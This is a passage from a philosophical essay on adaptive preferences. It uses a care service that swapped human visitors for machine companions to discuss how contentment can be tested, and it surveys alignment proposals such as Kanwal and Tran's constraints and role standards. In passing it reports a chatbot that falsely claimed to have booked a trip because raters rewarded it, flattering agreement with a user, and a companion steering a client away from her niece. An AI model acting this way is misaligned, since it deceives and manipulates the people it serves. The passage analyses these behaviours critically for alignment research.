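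The manager's calculation avoids it. Even when she thought that a wrong rule would meet with silence 85 per cent of the time, silence lowered the probability of error slightly, from 0.3 to 0.29. Many complaints would have raised it, to 0.045 / (0.07 + 0.045), or about 0.39. Complaints and silence can't both make error more likely. If a critic insists that wrong rules meet with silence even more often than right ones, 95 per cent of the time, he may count silence as weak evidence of a wrong, since it raises the probability to 0.31. But he must then accept, as few critics would, that many complaints are evidence that the rule is right, because they would lower the probability to 0.015 / (0.07 + 0.015), or about 0.18.

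Discounting contentment therefore means giving it little weight in either direction. The critic's factual claim that clients have adapted could also be false. If clients had visitors again for long enough to get used to them and still preferred their machines, the critic would have to consider adaptation less likely, and the clients' satisfaction would be better evidence for the rule. The critic's moral claim that the service owes people company doesn't depend on clients being discontented. It needs its own argument, and someone could refute it by finding a flaw in that argument.

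### Satisfied on reflection

Another defender might accept all this and ask what is wrong if the clients learn the whole story, think it over and remain satisfied. Nothing could be wrong on theories that define a person's good by what she wants when informed.

But the clients' standards may have adapted along with their wants, and a newcomer may know that visits once existed without knowing what they were like. The defender has a much stronger case if clients have recent experience of both arrangements, know why the service ended the visits and have heard the arguments on the other side. Williams's principle would then give us no reason to dismiss their acceptance, because their reasons for it wouldn't depend on the service's power.

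Clients in that position could probably release the service from its duty to them, even if the AI system had been wrong about what it owed them. But they could not release it from its duty to clients who want visitors, or who have never had the chance to find out whether they do. Their answer also would not show that the managers had been entitled to end the visits ten years earlier, when nobody had asked them. Similarly, if the accountant's client learned of the thefts and said she would gladly have given him the money, he would still have stolen from her.

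## How to test contentment without waiting for complaints

A client of the care service can't be satisfied on reflection unless she has something to reflect on, such as recent experience of visitors or an honest account of why they stopped coming. The managers could give her both without waiting for her to complain. They should first decide what result would be evidence that she isn't satisfied on reflection. Otherwise a manager who hopes that clients are happy can explain away any sign that they aren't.

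### Giving the option back

The most direct test is to let people live with the alternative for a while and then ask them again how much they value it. If they value it more than before, their earlier contentment depended partly on not having it.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran a test of this kind, with life without Facebook as the alternative. They asked 2,743 American users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 60 per cent would do it for less than $102. The researchers paid a random subset of this group to leave and compared them with the rest, who stayed.

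Those who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news but were less politically polarised. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Afterwards they valued Facebook up to 14 per cent less than the comparison group did, and several weeks later they were still using its app about 22 per cent less.

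This counts only slightly against the users' earlier attachment. Someone who had wanted $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks would now want about $86. The experiment also left out everyone who had asked for more than $102, so it couldn't test the most attached users. The care service would have the same difficulty with clients who refuse even one visitor. People who used Facebook less afterwards may have learned that they were better off without it, or they may just have lost the habit. Elster wanted to send his farm labourer back to the farm to distinguish between these two explanations.

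A trial of visits could also make the clients' contentment look sounder than it is. After ten years the service has no experienced visitors, and a stranger from an agency who comes for six weeks is a poor substitute for someone a client has known since her husband was alive. A client who knows that the visits will end again also has a reason not to get fond of anyone. A fair trial would need to last months, and the managers would have to be willing to continue the visits if clients wanted them.

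### Asking what people want for everyone

When one person leaves Facebook, her friends stay on it. Some people may use a product mainly because everyone around them does. In an experiment that changes one person's situation at a time, this will count as evidence that they benefit from the product.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated the two by asking American college students about TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. They asked how much a student would have to be paid to leave a platform while other students stayed, and how much she would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone to leave together. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, gives the sample as more than 1,000 students.

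According to Brookings (2026), almost all the users would have paid to keep their access as things stood. On average, they wanted roughly $50 to leave either platform on their own for four weeks. But the average user would have paid about $24 for TikTok to disappear for everyone, and about $6 for Instagram to do so. These last two figures come from a newsletter's account of the study, *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, which also reports that 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were worse off because the platforms existed. Bursztyn and his co-authors call this a product market trap.

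These students hadn't adapted. They knew what they would rather have, but nobody had asked them. Sales figures and satisfaction surveys record only what each person wants given what everyone else is doing. The managers could make the same mistake by asking a client only whether she would give up her companion, since she will say no if the alternative is an empty flat. They should also ask whether she would prefer a service that sent everyone visitors, and treat a yes as evidence against the contentment in their surveys.

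The question has two weaknesses. A client who has fully adapted will also answer it contentedly, and a wish for something to disappear can be meddlesome, like Mr A's wish that Ms B not read a certain book. According to the newsletter, 57 per cent of all students, including those who didn't use TikTok, preferred a world without it. The preference of a non-user who wants to take TikTok away from people who enjoy it deserves less weight than that of a user who feels trapped.

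### People who have lived both ways

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed judging which of two pleasures is more valuable by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to, that one is more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. Clients who have had both visitors and machine companions would be competent judges. If most of them preferred visitors, their contentment with the companions would be in doubt.

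Mill saw that the people who judge between pleasures could themselves adapt. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" and said it soon dies in most young people if their work and company don't keep it in use. They then turn to lesser pleasures because these are the only ones they can get, or the only ones they can still enjoy. He doubted that anyone who remained equally able to enjoy both kinds had ever calmly preferred the lower.

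That reply is risky, because a critic could use it to disqualify every judge who disagrees with him. If a client prefers her companion, he can say that she must have lost the capacity to enjoy visitors. He needs a separate way to check whether she has lost it. For example, a researcher could record whether she laughs and talks during a visit, and only then ask which arrangement she prefers. This test might well show that the care service's first client, who gave up visitors because they tired her, can still enjoy them.

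Researchers can also vary the order to measure how far the judges have adapted. Suppose 100 clients have companions for six months and then visitors, while another 100 have visitors first. The figures below are invented.

| Share who prefer visitors | Visitors last | Companions last | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possible result | 72% | 70% | Recent experience hardly matters, so the judges are fairly reliable |
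| Second possible result | 75% | 35% | Many clients prefer whatever they had most recently |

In the second case, 55 per cent of clients prefer visitors overall, but this majority is weak evidence, because the results differ by 40 percentage points between two groups that differ only in the order of their experiences. Even a reliable majority would show the managers only which arrangement most clients find better, and it wouldn't override any claim the minority has.

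### Telling people where their preference came from

Colburn's account of covert influence suggests an easier test: tell people how a preference arose and see whether they keep it. The managers could give each client a page showing her answers from ten years ago beside her current ones, the date her visits stopped, and the reason. If she says she had forgotten how much she enjoyed the visits and asks for a visitor, her contentment depended on not having this history in mind.

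The test misses clients who quickly find new reasons for what they already want, and those who have got out of the habit of company. It can also raise a false alarm, since a client may turn against her companion because she is angry with the managers, or because she thinks they want her to. To check for this, the managers could give some clients a page of the same length about a change unrelated to company, such as a new caterer. If these clients turn against their companions just as much, the history isn't what changed the other clients' minds.

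The managers would also have to decide when to ask. Philosophers often suggest that people's real preferences are those they would have if calm, well informed and unhurried. Franklin and colleagues point out that this description depends on preferences about how to decide, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. A client might read the page on a quiet morning and want nothing, then ask for a visitor on the anniversary of her husband's death. Counting only the first answer would be arbitrary.

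### Measures that don't depend on what people say

Because people like the Singur widows may hardly mention ill health, researchers often compare what people say with what they can observe. They might record clients' weight, falls and weekly hours spent with another person. Clients' contentment is doubtful if they fare as badly on these measures as people who complain. Suppose satisfied clients spend half an hour a week with another person, while clients of a neighbouring service who say they are lonely spend four hours. It would be surprising if the satisfied clients needed so much less company.

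The result depends heavily on which condition the researchers measure. A machine companion that calls a nurse promptly may well improve its client's health, so a manager who looked only at health might conclude that the new arrangement was better in every way. He would see a large loss if he counted hours of company, but he would count them only if he already thought company mattered. Once the service has a target for hours, staff may meet it by sending visitors who sit looking at their phones.

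Clients may reasonably find this paternalistic. A woman who loves solitude doesn't want a manager to add up her hours and conclude that she is deprived. Following Sen, the managers could measure her opportunities instead, such as how long a person takes to come when a client asks for one. If the result is bad, they can offer her company, which she is free to refuse. Some paternalism remains, because they chose to offer company rather than, say, a lift to church, and because a monthly offer can start to feel like pressure.

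### Tests for systems that learn from their users

Developers of AI systems can often record what people value before the system influences them, a chance the care service's managers lost ten years ago. They could ask new users a short set of questions, repeat it every few months, and ask the same questions of people who don't have the system yet. A company that releases its product gradually can choose at random who gets it first and use those still waiting as the comparison group. If users' values change much more than those of the people waiting, the system is probably part of the reason, and users' satisfaction is weaker evidence that it serves them well.

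Comparison groups become less useful as a system spreads. Suppose an assistant persuades its users that old people shouldn't expect visits, and the users repeat this to friends who don't have access yet. Both groups' opinions will shift, so the difference between them will understate the assistant's influence. Researchers can reduce the problem by introducing the system town by town, but this won't help much if the idea spreads through national news or if everyone already has the product.

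Developers can also wait before asking users for a rating. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot falsely claimed to have booked a trip because simulated users rewarded this. A real traveller would probably change her rating when she reached the airport. Delay would also help with the man who broke a promise to his sister and gave a thumbs up to the AI system that took his side. A month later, his sister may have stopped speaking to him, and a developer would learn even more by asking her too. But delay helps only if people discover the consequences and still mind them. The care service's clients know that their visitors have gone, but they mind less as time passes, so their ratings improve the longer the managers wait.

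It would be better to predict such changes before releasing a system. Carroll and his colleagues proposed a way to do this in their 2022 paper on recommender systems. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, use it to estimate how a new recommender would shift people's tastes, and penalise shifts that depart too far from those they consider safe. In their simulation, recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative strategies and still kept users engaged. But such a model can't reliably predict influence unlike anything in its records, and no company has ten years of records of old people living with machine companions.

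### Limits on how a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose building such checks into an AI system's objective. They argue that systems that interact with people will inevitably influence what those people want, so designers should govern the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. The system would try to improve a person's wellbeing, but only in ways that meet five constraints. The table applies these constraints to the second client, assuming that she has a machine companion and has fully adapted.

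| Constraint | What it requires | Result for the second client |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values don't conflict too much | Probably met, because she no longer wants what she lacks |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she doesn't wish things had gone differently | Met, because she judges by the preferences she has by then |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where they would have gone under some baseline | Depends on the baseline |
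| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect her preferences don't grow | Met if the companion tells her nothing false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it protects her future options | Not met if it is unsure and lets her friendships lapse |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the rule that scores a system by a person's final self, because adapting helps a person pass the test. Epistemic integrity would rule out a companion falsely telling a client that her niece finds her boring. But Kanwal and Tran deliberately limit it to factual errors, so it wouldn't rule out telling her that frail old people are owed no company.

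Bounded influence comes closest to measuring adaptation. At each step *t*, the designer estimates the distance Δ(*t*) between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those expected under the baseline. The system must keep every Δ(*t*) below one limit and their sum below another. Kanwal and Tran want to restrict both the size and the speed of changes, but their formula's limit on each step restricts only how far she may be from the baseline, so a sudden change would pass if it were small enough. The sum, meanwhile, keeps growing for as long as a difference lasts. If a client's liking for visits fell one point below the baseline in the first month and stayed there, the sum would reach 120 after ten years of monthly measurements, even though the client's liking hadn't changed since that first month. To limit speed, a designer would have to check how much the distance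 changed from one month to the next.

The choice of baseline matters more than these details. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention is a suitable baseline in some settings, while the baseline for an AI tutor might be a human one. If the baseline for the second client is living alone without a companion, her companion has hardly influenced her, because she would probably have lost interest in visitors anyway. If the baseline is continued visits, the companion's influence looks very large. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences already reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction, and that designers must decide which changes count as improvements.

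Kanwal and Tran call their model a sketch and leave open how to measure distance and where to set the limits. In practice, the model would help mainly by making designers write these choices down, where others could challenge them. The constraint on empowerment seems the most useful for the care service, because it doesn't require anyone to know what the client really wants. A companion that followed it would keep her in touch with her niece while there was still doubt.

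### Standards that come with a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. If a person's preferences have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones, so an AI system can't find out which to serve just by learning more about her. They would have the system follow standards suited to its social role, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road. It could still use preferences as evidence of what people value.

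They observe that some AI training already works like this, since the people who compare a chatbot's answers often judge which is more helpful or truthful rather than which they would like for themselves. They propose that general assistants be held to the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what someone wants, leaves hard choices to her, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and won't harm other people on her behalf.

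A role standard for machine companions might require them to offer regularly to help a client see other people, and never to discourage her from doing so. An inspector could check this from conversation records, however high the ratings were, and would catch the companion that changed the subject whenever its client thought of inviting her niece. A standard for advisers could also have helped at the beginning, by requiring the managers' AI system to treat what the service owed its clients as a hard choice and set out both sides. The managers might then have argued about it for longer.

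Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards. They suggest it can make sense to give more weight to the people a harm affects most, partly because they tend to know more about it. This is sensible when the harm is an insult that others don't notice, but adaptation can make the people most affected less aware of the harm. After ten years, the clients who have lost most may be the least likely to ask for visits. Where people haven't actually agreed, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use standards that people would hypothetically agree to, which brings back the problem of working out what contented people would want in better circumstances.

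Professional standards are a partial answer, because they can outlast changes in what clients expect. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment. A developer who averaged their preferences could miss this difference. Nurses who helped to write the standard for a companion might well insist on human contact even if no client had mentioned it. Li also warns that participation burdens the people affected with explaining their values, and that how well it works may depend on whether they have the means to take part. Frail people who live alone are among the least likely to have meetings they can attend, organisers to represent them or transport.

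### What the managers would have found

At best, the measurements could have shown the managers that satisfaction was poor evidence for the new rule, but not that they owed their clients visits. The table gives a rough judgement of what each test would have done if the managers had used it.

| Test | Would it have exposed the problem? |
|---|---|
| Restoring visits | Probably, if the trial was long and the visitors were good |
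| Asking what clients want for everyone | Yes in the first years, but less and less as they adapted |
| Asking clients who know both arrangements | Probably, if the managers varied the order |
| Telling clients how their preference arose | For some, but not for those who had simply lost the habit of company |
| Measuring health | Perhaps not, since the companions call nurses |
| Measuring access to human company | Yes, if someone thought to measure it |
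| Recording preferences first and keeping a comparison group | Yes, and it would have shown how fast clients were changing |
| Asking for ratings later | No, because later ratings were higher |
| Limiting how far companions may change clients | Only with continued visits as the baseline |
| A role standard that requires human contact | Yes, if people had written it before the managers took the AI system's advice and the managers had kept to it |

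Timing matters for nearly all of these tests. In the first year, the managers could have surveyed everyone, then ended visits in a randomly chosen half of their districts. Suppose that after two years, clients who still had visitors rated visits 8 and companions 5, as everyone had at the start. Clients who had lost their visitors rated both 6. The managers would have known that withdrawing the visits had changed what clients wanted, and they would still have had trained visitors to send back. If the clients were owed company, the trial would have wronged half of them for two years, instead of all of them for ten, as ending all the visits did.

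A manager who wanted to save money could have read the same figures as good news, because they were also evidence that clients get over losing visits. Someone would have had to answer that the clients were owed visits whether or not they got over losing them. The visitors, the families and the clients who still looked forward to Thursdays could have made that argument in the first year, if the managers had asked them.
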